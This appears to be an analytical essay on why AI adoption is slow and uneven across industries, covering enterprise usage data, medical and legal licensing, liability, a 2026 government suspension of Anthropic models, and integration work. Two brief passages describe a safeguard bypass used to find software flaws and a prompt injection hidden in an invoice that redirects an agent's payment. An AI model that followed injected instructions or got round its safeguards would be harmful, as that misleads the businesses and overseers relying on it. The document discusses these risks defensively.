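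*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. This is a fair point, because slow early growth is consistent with both views. If AI did a thousandth of all work and its share doubled every year, it would still do less than a hundredth after three years, but about half after nine. The first few years of data therefore can't show which view is right.

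Another objection is that human speed would limit AI less if AI could fit itself into an organisation much as a skilled new employee does. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI may improve itself but that nothing comparable speeds up its adoption. The title also refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms drive out old ones. On this view, an industry can change even if its slow organisations don't learn. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself, though they expect outside obstacles to hold even then.

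### No vacancy for a language model

In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern Branwen suggests that people who can't find a use for AI ask whether they could give the task to an unpaid human assistant who knew only what was in the emailed instructions. If they couldn't, the problem is how they have arranged their work, and a more capable model won't help much.

Branwen, a writer and researcher, gave the example of a short essay on why cats bite people who stroke them. The finished piece was worth perhaps $100, and the models of the time (late 2024) contributed less than 5 percent of that. They knew enough about cats, but they didn't have Branwen's notes, couldn't edit the website's files and wrote in a style Branwen disliked. If a system had been able to turn a one-sentence idea into a finished draft on the site, Branwen could have used it about ten times a month and would happily have paid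 $1,000. With the models available, Branwen found it hard to spend more than $50.

Organisations have the same difficulty, because nobody designed them with AI in mind. Branwen writes that there are few valuable "AI-shaped holes". A company that could work well only with a language model would have failed long before language models existed, so the companies that survive have jobs designed for people. A claims handler's job, for example, mixes reading documents with phoning customers, remembering last year's dispute and knowing which manager to ask.

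This helps to explain the order in which fields adopt AI. Some fields have long sent work to outsiders in writing, so they already have tasks that pass Branwen's test. A publisher that emails manuscripts to freelance translators can send one to a model instead and change little else. A company that gives its customer service staff a script can give the same script to a model. A primary school or a building site has far less work of this kind, however capable the model is.

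Parts of the cat example are out of date. By 2026, agents could search a writer's notes and edit the files directly, so better products provided some of what Branwen had lacked. Branwen also doesn't expect the change to be smooth. A model may be of little use to someone for years and then become able to do the whole job, at which point it no longer needs people to make a place for it in their work. In that case, slow adoption today would be a poor guide to how quickly things change later.

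### What ChatGPT's business customers do with it

The best evidence on how far AI has spread inside organisations comes from OpenAI's records. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version a company buys and manages for its staff, from January 2024 to March 2026. The researchers all worked for OpenAI or were under contract to it. They linked usage to job titles and, for public companies, to financial accounts. Software sorted the messages by task so that nobody had to read them. To compare organisations at the same stage, the researchers looked at 1,764 of them six months after each had signed up, and at the 17.4 million messages these had sent.

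Use grew quickly. If ChatGPT wrote 100 tokens for these customers in June 2025, it wrote about 700 in March 2026. Roughly 400 of those went to organisations that had already joined by June, so half of the growth came from existing customers. Use also sped up in early 2026 among new and old customers at the same moment. If organisations simply needed time to learn, the older customers should have sped up first. Something must have reached them all together, perhaps a better model, which is just what one would expect of a technology that its supplier improves centrally. (Tokens are an imperfect measure, since a model that gives longer answers raises the count without anyone changing how they work.)

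Use within organisations is broad. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up 11 percent of weekly users whose work the study could observe, executives 9 percent, and finance and marketing about 5 percent each. Over half of users wrote or edited documents with ChatGPT in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical work on a computer.

People in different industries used AI for surprisingly similar things. Finance workers were more likely to try it on tax questions, and retailers on marketing, but in every industry most messages were for documents, technical work and correspondence. These uses need the least co-invention, since a bank and a retailer write a polite reply in much the same way. They resemble email in 2000, which spread evenly because each firm could use it without redesigning anything.

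The study's data don't show whether the documents changed anything else. They also leave out the API, through which firms build AI into their own software, so they probably miss much of the deepest use. The public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were also much larger than other public companies, with median revenue of $2.3 billion against $210 million. They had spent more per employee on research and administration in earlier years, which may have left them better at reorganising. Among the buyers, however, larger companies used ChatGPT less per employee, which suggests that large firms find it easier to buy AI than to get it used throughout the company.

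Government data suggest that most firms have not changed how they work very much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a representative US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms that used AI in their business, 57 percent used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of firms said it helped with existing tasks, and only 2 percent had cut jobs because of it. Firms that used AI more widely also tended to perform better, which could be because wide use improves performance or because well-run firms find it easier to use AI widely.

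### What managers and workers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity over the next three years, but by only 1.4 percent.

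Executives may not notice small savings spread over many people. If a tenth of a firm's staff each save two hours in a 40-hour week, the firm saves half a percent of its working time, which is easy to miss in a year when sales move by five percent. People may also spend the time they save on improving their work, or on something else. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms up to early 2026, but it can't rule out modest ones.

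Some workers resist AI. Lichtenberg cites an April survey of 2,400 office workers in which 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, and another in which 54 percent had avoided their company's AI tools at least once in the past month and done the work by hand. The firms behind these surveys sell AI or help companies adopt it, and "sabotage" can include many kinds of behaviour, so the figures may well be too high. Still, 30 percent of the self-described saboteurs said they didn't want AI to take their job, which is a believable motive. A factory owner could install a motor without the machinists' help, but redesigning a claims office depends on what the claims handlers know, and they have little reason to explain it if they expect to be replaced.

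### Learning by asking

Retraining should be easier than it was for earlier technologies. A manager who once had to wait for the computing department to explain a fall in sales can now ask a model in ordinary English. Somebody still has to connect the model to the sales records, but the manager doesn't have to learn a query language.

People can also learn to use a model by asking it for help. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to show manufacturers what a motor could do. An accountant can describe the month's work to a model, ask which parts it could help with and get a worked example in a minute. The advice may be wrong, particularly about the model's own weaknesses, but trying it takes very little time or money.

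This kind of teaching may reduce staggering more than it shortens the first adopters' delay. In Bresnahan's account, lessons from a technology's early users took years to reach later ones through consultants and employees who changed jobs. Once somebody has published a good way of checking AI-written contracts, a model can explain it to a lawyer in a small town as easily as to one in New York. But early adopters have to work out a method before anyone can pass it on, and they may prefer to keep a profitable one to themselves.

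People also have to want to learn. Joshua Wöhle, who runs a company that trains workers to use AI, told Fortune that "most people hate learning" and would avoid it if they could. Chatterji and colleagues found that the heaviest users were trainees and others early in their careers, who sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Managers and executives sent fewer than average. The people who get the most practice with AI therefore tend to have little authority to change how the firm works.

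Many workers use AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports a survey in which 62 percent of American adults used generative AI at home or at work by May 2026. In the Census data, workers at 23 percent of firms used AI for their tasks, but only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. The software company TinyFish's newsletter reports, from the same data, that at nearly 7 percent of firms workers used AI that the firm had never adopted. At another 2.5 percent, the firm had adopted AI but no worker seemed to be using it.

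This kind of adoption skips the purchasing department, so it can spread about as quickly in cautious industries as in bold ones. Personal computers entered offices in a similar way in the 1980s. Bresnahan distinguishes such personal uses, which require little co-invention, from organisational ones, which change several people's jobs together. A nurse who drafts letters with a chatbot may save half an hour a day. To shorten the wait for surgery, the hospital would have to change how it books theatres, surgeons and beds, which no nurse can do alone.

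### Firms with nothing to reorganise

A new firm can avoid most of this by designing its jobs around AI from the start. It has no old routines to change and no staff whose jobs are under threat. In a working paper cited by Chatterji and colleagues, Kim and Koning find that such "AI-native" startups are smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers. Growing industries had a similar advantage with electric motors because they were building new factories anyway.

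For an industry to change in this way, the new firms have to win customers from the old ones. If they start with 1 percent of the market and double their share every year, they will have half the market in less than six years. If their share grows by 20 percent a year, it will take more than twenty years. Branwen expects the slower change, in which new organisations replace old ones "through decades of bleeding".

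The pace is likely to differ a lot between fields. A new software company can double its customers without opening an office, and customers can switch to it in an afternoon. A new accounting firm has to persuade clients to move years of records and trust it with their taxes. A new hospital needs a building, a licence and several hundred nurses before it can treat anyone, so patients may have to wait for existing hospitals to change how they work.

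## Do laws and licences still delay AI field by field?

Laws on particular uses of AI still delay its adoption, and by different amounts in different fields. A hospital that has reorganised every ward around AI may still need permission to use it. An American company needs approval before it can sell software that diagnoses disease, only a licensed lawyer may speak for a client in court, and a lender must tell a rejected applicant why. Programming has almost no such rules, which is one more reason it adopted AI first. Other laws govern the model itself. If a government forbids a company to offer a model, every field that uses the model loses it on the same day.

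### An eye test for people with diabetes

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* describes the three main routes through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A high-risk device needs premarket approval, the most demanding of the three. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through "de novo" review. A device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market needs only 510(k) clearance.

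IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, took the de novo route. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to diagnose patients without a specialist checking the images. Clinics uploaded the photographs to a server that ran the software, so delivery was about as quick as it is for today's hosted models. The maker tested the system on 900 patients in the first half of 2017 and applied to the FDA in January 2018, and the FDA authorised it that April.

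Payment took much longer than the FDA's three-month review. The test had no billing code of its own until January 2021, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set no national price until 2022. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford searched a large database of insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this kind of test by June 2023. Around 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them should have their eyes checked every year or two. Six years after the trial, routine use had hardly begun. Clinics also had to buy a suitable camera, so rules and payment don't explain the whole delay.

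Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that medical AI often takes three to five years to come into wide use after it matches human accuracy in research. For IDx-DR, five years would have been too short an estimate. The report cites one source for the range, which covers approval, fitting the system into clinical work and training doctors together, so it can't show how much of the delay comes from the law.

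Approval delays AI more in some parts of medicine than in others. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) points out that compliance is a fixed cost that depends on the device's type and risk. If it comes to $5 million, that is 10 cents a test over 50 million tests for a common disease, but $500 a test over 10,000 tests for a rare one. The first device of its kind also makes clearance easier for the next. EyeArt, a rival eye test, got 510(k) clearance in 2020 by showing that it was equivalent to IDx-DR.

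Approval also applies to a particular version of the software. A programmer can use a better model on the day it comes out, but a company that puts the same model into a diagnostic device may have to test it and apply for approval again. The FDA now approves some planned changes in advance, which shortens the wait for small improvements. Medicine can still fall behind again each time a new model brings a larger improvement.

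Hospitals also need to keep checking AI tools after approval, because a tool that was accurate in its trial can become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanners or starts to see different patients. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) reports that most radiology departments lack the staff and systems to do this.

### A prescription without a doctor

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, and it can't start a new treatment or change an existing one.

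According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. The state didn't have to rewrite its medical laws, and such an agreement can be made much faster than a law can be passed. But the agreement is temporary, and each of the other 49 states would have to make its own.

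Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah has three phases over 12 months, according to Healthesystems. In the first phase, a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients. The pilot was still in that phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered the results of the first five months, so Fortune was premature in announcing it as "no doctor required". "Right now it's still humans in the loop," said Pavelle of Doctronic.

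The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and, as TechTarget reports, passed the other 28 percent to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. So out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a physician would not have. Those disagreements may not have been dangerous, since doctors also disagree with one another. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

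The clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah objected that the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). In May the state's AI office examined whether to require that Doctronic have access to a patient's health record from a traditional doctor (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). That requirement would make the pilot safer for some patients but harder to use for those without a regular doctor, who may need it most.

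Few researchers are testing AI that acts this independently. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and classed 184 of them, about 2 percent, as closed-loop or semi-autonomous. A closed-loop system acts on its own measurements, as an insulin pump does when it adjusts the dose. Trials of AI that works with language nearly tripled, from 246 in 2018–2021 to 695 in 2022–2025, so more applications for approval will probably follow.

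### Only a lawyer may sign

American states forbid people from practising law without a licence. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, planned to have an AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, warned of prosecution and possible jail. Licensed lawyers may use AI to prepare their work, but they remain responsible for it. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

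The need for a signature limits how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose a contract takes three hours to draft and half an hour to check. If AI drafts it instantly but a lawyer still has to check it, the lawyer can finish seven contracts in the time one used to take. A better model can't raise that number unless it makes contracts quicker to check. If the law let the AI issue contracts alone, the lawyer's time would no longer set a limit.

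Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former member of the European Parliament, argued in an interview with Epoch AI that gains are gradual while people have to supervise AI for mistakes, because their time is the bottleneck. When AI can work alone, a profession may change suddenly after years of little apparent change. But Garicano also expects professions to defend themselves, with bar associations insisting that nobody can sell a house without a lawyer's signature.

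A licensing rule can keep AI under supervision long after it is good enough to work alone. AI would then start to do so at different times in different professions, depending on each profession's legal power as well as how hard its work is. Licensing protects lawyers and doctors in this way, but most translators need no licence. It also protects clients who can't judge the work for themselves, so a delay isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody yet knows how long such rules will outlast the need for them, because AI has only recently become good enough at professional work to test them.

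### Who pays for a mistake?

Even when the law permits a use, somebody has to pay if it goes wrong. Suppose an AI system saves a clinic $20 on every scan it reads, and one scan in 50,000 leads to a $500,000 claim for a missed disease. Claims then cost an average of $10 a scan, so the clinic still saves $10 a scan overall.

An insurer with no record of past claims can't know the claim rate. It might reasonably guess anything between one claim in 100,000 scans and one in 10,000, which works out to $5 to $50 a scan in expected claims. If it charges $50, the clinic loses money by using the AI. And if no clinic uses the AI, the insurer never gets the record that would let it charge less.

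Liability delays AI much less where mistakes do little harm. A shop that publishes a clumsy product description can correct it the same afternoon, so it hardly needs insurance against AI errors. A mistake by a clinic, an engineering firm or a pension adviser might cause a loss larger than a year's profit. Liability therefore leads fields to adopt AI at different times, even if the AI is equally accurate in all of them.

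The company behind IDx-DR got around the problem by accepting responsibility for the system's errors and buying its own malpractice insurance. A company can do this for one narrow test with a known error rate, but it would be much riskier for the developer of a general model, whose customers may use it for anything. Insurers have also become more cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

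Liability law for AI is still changing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) compares the rules in three regions. The United States has no federal law on liability for AI, so courts and states are working it out case by case. The European Union has told its members to apply strict liability to AI products by 9 December 2026, so an injured person will have to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. In China, the provider of a generative model is responsible for its output. Clear liability rules may raise a developer's costs, but they can also speed up adoption because hospitals and their insurers know what they would have to pay for.

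### Faster discovery, the same trials

Garicano also cites regulation as a reason to doubt that AI will bring very rapid economic growth. AI could propose any number of new proteins, but a company can't sell a medicine until the FDA approves it, and patients don't benefit until doctors learn to use it. Garicano thinks people in Silicon Valley overlook this because they mostly see AI at work in programming.

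Suppose a medicine takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery four times faster, cutting it to one year, the total falls by only a quarter, from twelve years to nine. Much of the remaining time is spent giving the drug to patients and waiting to see its effects, which a careful company would have to do even without a regulator.

But AI can help without shortening trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Garicano's argument is therefore stronger on when the first benefits arrive than on how large they eventually become.

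### Advice that no rule covered

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. They didn't have to wait for the approvals and billing codes that delayed IDx-DR. The FDA regulates software according to its maker's intended use, so a company needs authorisation to sell a model as a retinal test but usually not to sell it as a general assistant, even though patients can also ask the assistant about their eyes.

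People can also get legal help from chatbots. A tenant can have one draft a letter to the landlord and, since Americans may represent themselves in most courts, can file papers it helped to write. Medicine is stricter about acting on advice, because patients can't prescribe most drugs for themselves, however good the advice is. The law delays acts that need a licence much more than the advice that comes before them.

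Unregulated AI advice may help most where professionals are scarce. Garicano gives the example of a village in Ghana without good medical care, where an AI doctor would be a great improvement. But unlike IDx-DR's diagnoses, this advice does not have to be tested before it reaches the public, so its wide use is poor evidence that it is good.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Rules on the model itself became important in June 2026, just after Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

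| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both, and Anthropic switches them off worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
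| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 8 July | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The government reportedly completes a framework for new models but doesn't publish it |

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence, with no public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled the models for everyone.

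The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that less capable models could find them too. It warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

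Customers in every field lost Fable at the same moment, so the order delayed AI with almost no staggering between fields. The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working, and Fable had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it. If the government had withdrawn every Claude model after a year of use, hospitals and law firms that had rebuilt their work around Claude would have been in far more trouble than those that had changed nothing.

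The terms of Fable's return affected programmers more than translators and accountants, who could use the model as before. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique the researchers had used. The company says the classifier works in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Fable passes the blocked requests to an older model.

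The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a question to a model and gets an answer never receives the model. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

### Permission before release

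Hosting makes this kind of order possible. Rozenshtein points out that when customers use a model through an API, its weights (parameters) never leave the company's servers. The company can therefore withdraw the model from every customer within hours, whereas General Electric could not have shut off every electric motor in 1910 if a government had ordered it to.

The government can also act before a model comes out. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer. The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence.

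Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the result is nonetheless a licensing system. After Anthropic's experience in June, OpenAI had good reason to agree when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Conner is a critic of the administration, and two cases in one summer don't establish how the system will work. But the government has made the system hard to judge by keeping the framework secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it.

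A review of this kind delays every field by about the same amount, unless some customers get the model early. The order lets the government help choose trusted partners, and it aims to strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure, so an electricity company might get a new model weeks before a school does. GPT-5.6's limited launch lasted about 12 days before the government cleared a wider one. That is much shorter than the years medical AI has to wait, but future reviews may take longer.

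China requires a security assessment and an official filing before a company can offer a generative model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025, and conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. In August 2026, the European Union gained powers to enforce its rules on the most capable general models. It has separate rules for particular uses, such as hiring, so a developer can comply with the rules for models while its customers are still working to comply with the rules for uses.

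### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is much harder to withdraw, because a letter to the developer won't delete copies that others have downloaded. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

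The day after Anthropic switched off Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the timing as a response to the ban. Z.ai must have trained the model before the ban, but it may well have timed the release to follow it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before June, so the ban can't have caused much of it. The earlier growth means that many customers already had an alternative that the US government couldn't switch off.

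Governments still have some control over how people use open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. Most customers need a company to host a large model, and Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would leave the weights in circulation but could cut off small firms, while a bank with its own data centre might be able to keep running the models itself.

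## Can AI systems do their own integration work?

Engineers use "integration" to mean connecting an AI system to an organisation's data, software, permissions and routines so that the system can do real work there. Unlike a motor, which could not redesign the lathe it was going to drive, an AI model may be able to do some of this work itself, because it can read manuals, write software and draft a training guide.

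A wholesaler that receives 20,000 invoices a year might want an agent to check them and pay the correct ones. The agent can help with every step of the integration, but each step also requires a decision that only a person or the company can make.

| Step | What an agent can do | What needs someone's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the task | Sort the accounts department's emails and show where the hours go | Choosing the task, and letting the agent see the emails |
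| Reading documents | Read every supplier contract and the accounts manual in minutes | Opening confidential contracts to it |
| Connecting data and old software | Write code that links the order records to the payment system | Approving changes to a system that pays out real money |
| Obtaining permissions | List the access it needs and fill in the security forms | Granting the access |
| Testing | Process last year's invoices and compare the results with what the company paid | Deciding how many errors are acceptable |
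| Assigning responsibility | Draft the new procedure | Agreeing to answer for a wrong payment |

Some of the information the agent needs isn't written down. A clerk may know that one supplier always bills twice in December and sends a refund in January. The agent can ask the clerk if it realises there is something to ask.

A more capable agent will still need permission to use the payment system. If it could grant itself access, so could a thief who had taken control of it. An outsider who sends an invoice might also hide an instruction in it telling the agent to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. Developers have made such attacks harder but haven't eliminated them, so the wholesaler's security staff have good reason to take their time before approving access.

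But managers can give some authority in advance. They might let the agent pay any invoice under $500 that matches an order and a delivery, and that one decision would cover thousands of payments. Much of the time approvals take is spent waiting. A security review that involves two days of work may sit in a queue for six weeks. An agent can shorten the work, but the wait depends on how many reviewers the company has and what else they have to do.

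### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks why AI should take so long to fit into the economy when skilled immigrants manage it almost at once. Patel, the podcaster, built on this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he called slow adoption "cope", an excuse for abilities that the models lack. The combined argument goes like this:

1. Skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants quickly find useful work in a new country.
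2. A sufficiently capable AI could do whatever they do to find it.
3. It would also have advantages over them. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes and pick up what its other copies had learned. An employer can't be sure how good a new recruit will be, but can test one copy of a model and then run a thousand.
4. Companies would therefore take on such an AI more easily than they take on people, and they hire people all the time.
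5. Most companies haven't taken on AI in this way, so today's models must lack something that skilled people have.

Byrnes argued that future AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies. Patel reversed the argument, drawing a conclusion about current models from slow adoption.

Immigrants don't always fit in so quickly. The Migration Policy Institute estimated in 2016 that about a quarter of college-educated immigrants in the United States were unemployed or in jobs that required no more than a high school diploma, compared with about 18 percent of US-born graduates. Language and prejudice explain some of the difference. Licensing requirements and employers who don't recognise foreign qualifications also contribute, and similar barriers could hold back a very capable AI.

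Companies also have a routine for hiring people, with a contract, a login, a manager and settled law on who is liable for their mistakes. Many are still working out the equivalent for AI agents. If an agent needs to read all the company's files on its first day, the company has to decide whether to grant access that new employees don't usually get. Copies of a model also share its faults. If 100 clerks each misread a different kind of invoice, colleagues will catch many of the errors, but 100 copies of one model may all misread the same kind and miss each other's errors.

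These objections make Patel's conclusion less certain but don't refute it. They mean that even a very capable AI might take a year or two to be integrated into a cautious company, so slow adoption would be weak evidence about its abilities during that time but strong evidence after ten years.

Patel's main evidence was revenue. He thought companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that matched human workers, and that the developers' revenue was about ten thousand times too low for their AI to be that good. The gap has since narrowed quickly. Patel has put the world's wages at over $50 trillion a year, which was about 5,000 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in January 2026 but only about 1,700 times its revenue in April. Including OpenAI and the other developers would lower both ratios.

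Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because competition can push the price of AI far below the wage for the same work. If AI did a tenth of the world's paid work at a hundredth of the wage, its developers would together earn only $50 billion.

### Amodei's reply

Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive in his February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*. Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, which startups adopt many months before large companies do, although a developer can set it up just as easily at a large company.

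A large company's lawyers have to approve an AI tool, and its security and compliance staff have to check it. Its leaders, who are further from the technology, have to see why they should spend $50 million on it. They then have to explain the decision to people two levels below them, who have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using the tool. Amodei said Anthropic discusses steps like these with customers every day, although many are so keen that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

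Integration takes time even when the model can do the technical part. Amodei gave the example of an old program that checks software before its release and has to change before the AI can be useful. The model can rewrite that program, but somebody has to notice the problem and tell the model to fix it.

The comparison is good evidence that something other than the model's ability causes delay, since the startup and the large company have access to the same model. But large companies often have older, more tangled software, on which the model may do worse. The comparison also explains only a delay of months, whereas Patel wanted to know why AI had done so little outside programming.

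Patel accepted that such obstacles would cause a slight slowdown, but he objected to the claim that the models already have the abilities and only adoption is missing. Amodei agreed with this objection. He said everyone in Washington would know if the "country of geniuses in a data center" he expects already existed. After it arrives, he thinks AI might take one or two years, and conceivably five, to earn trillions of dollars.

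Patel's best example comes from his own business, where he tried for years to make models pick the best clips from an interview transcript. The models did about a seven-out-of-ten job, but he kept paying people to do it because he could help a person improve over several months and had no similar way to help a model. Slow approvals can't explain his choice, because the task is entirely text and there was almost nothing to integrate, with no legal department or old software involved.

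Amodei said he rarely hears this complaint about programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it and start work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the project. If Patel is right, AI will fit in sooner wherever past work has left a full record. It would fit into a tax practice, which has years of returns and working papers, sooner than into a restaurant, where most of what a good head waiter knows about the regular customers was never written down.

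### What Patel changed his mind about

In December 2025, Patel expected AI to be able to do nearly all knowledge work within "the next decade or two". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) instead expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his forecast mainly because of progress in mathematics. In about three years, models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. He argues that AI research suits models even better than mathematics does, because developers can measure whether a change makes a model smarter without a deep theory of why it does.

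In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, posted eleven days later, Patel (2026) still said that companies use AI so little because the models lack a basic ability to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". He now expects developers to supply the missing ability sooner, because AI is speeding up their research.

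The cause of integration delays affects whether companies adopt AI at different times. A developer can release a model that learns on the job to all its customers at once, but each company has to deal with its own security reviews and old software.

Anthropic is a useful test case because it faces fewer obstacles to adopting its models than any customer does. It doesn't need a contract with a supplier, and its staff need little persuading. Patel cites the company's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's legal and management practices probably changed much less in those six months than its models did, so better models are the likelier cause of most of the rise.

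### Rewriting old software

Old software has long been one of the most expensive obstacles to integration, and AI has already helped companies replace some of it. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported that the company's AI tool had cut the time needed to upgrade a typical program to a newer version of Java from 50 developer-days to a few hours. Developers accepted 79 percent of the tool's changes without altering them. Jassy estimated the total saving at 4,500 years of work.

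Airbnb reported in 2025 that, with AI, its engineers took six weeks to rewrite nearly 3,500 files of automated tests, a job they had expected to take a year and a half by hand. The tests were written for a software library that the company wanted to stop using. The engineers' system had an AI model convert each file, ran the result, and returned any error messages to the model for another attempt. It finished three-quarters of the files in under four hours and had finished 97 percent after four more days of adjustments. Engineers completed the rest themselves, starting from the model's attempts.

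At Google, three developers used AI for 39 changes of this kind over a year, such as lengthening the identification numbers in a large program. The model wrote about 70 percent of the edits, and the developers estimated that it halved the time the work took. The gain was much smaller than Airbnb's, probably because people still had to find the right places in the code, review the edits and get the owners of each part to approve them.

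Sometimes nobody remembers what an old program is for. Morgan Stanley built a tool that translates code in old languages such as COBOL into plain English descriptions, which the bank's developers use to write a replacement. The bank said in 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours, about 140 years of one person's work.

These are the companies' own figures, and most compare the actual time with a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. Such guesses can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in software they knew well. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. When Patel raised this result, Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable and put them at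 15 to 20 percent overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. The models have improved so much since the trial that it is weak evidence of how they affect programmers' speed today, but it is still a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved.

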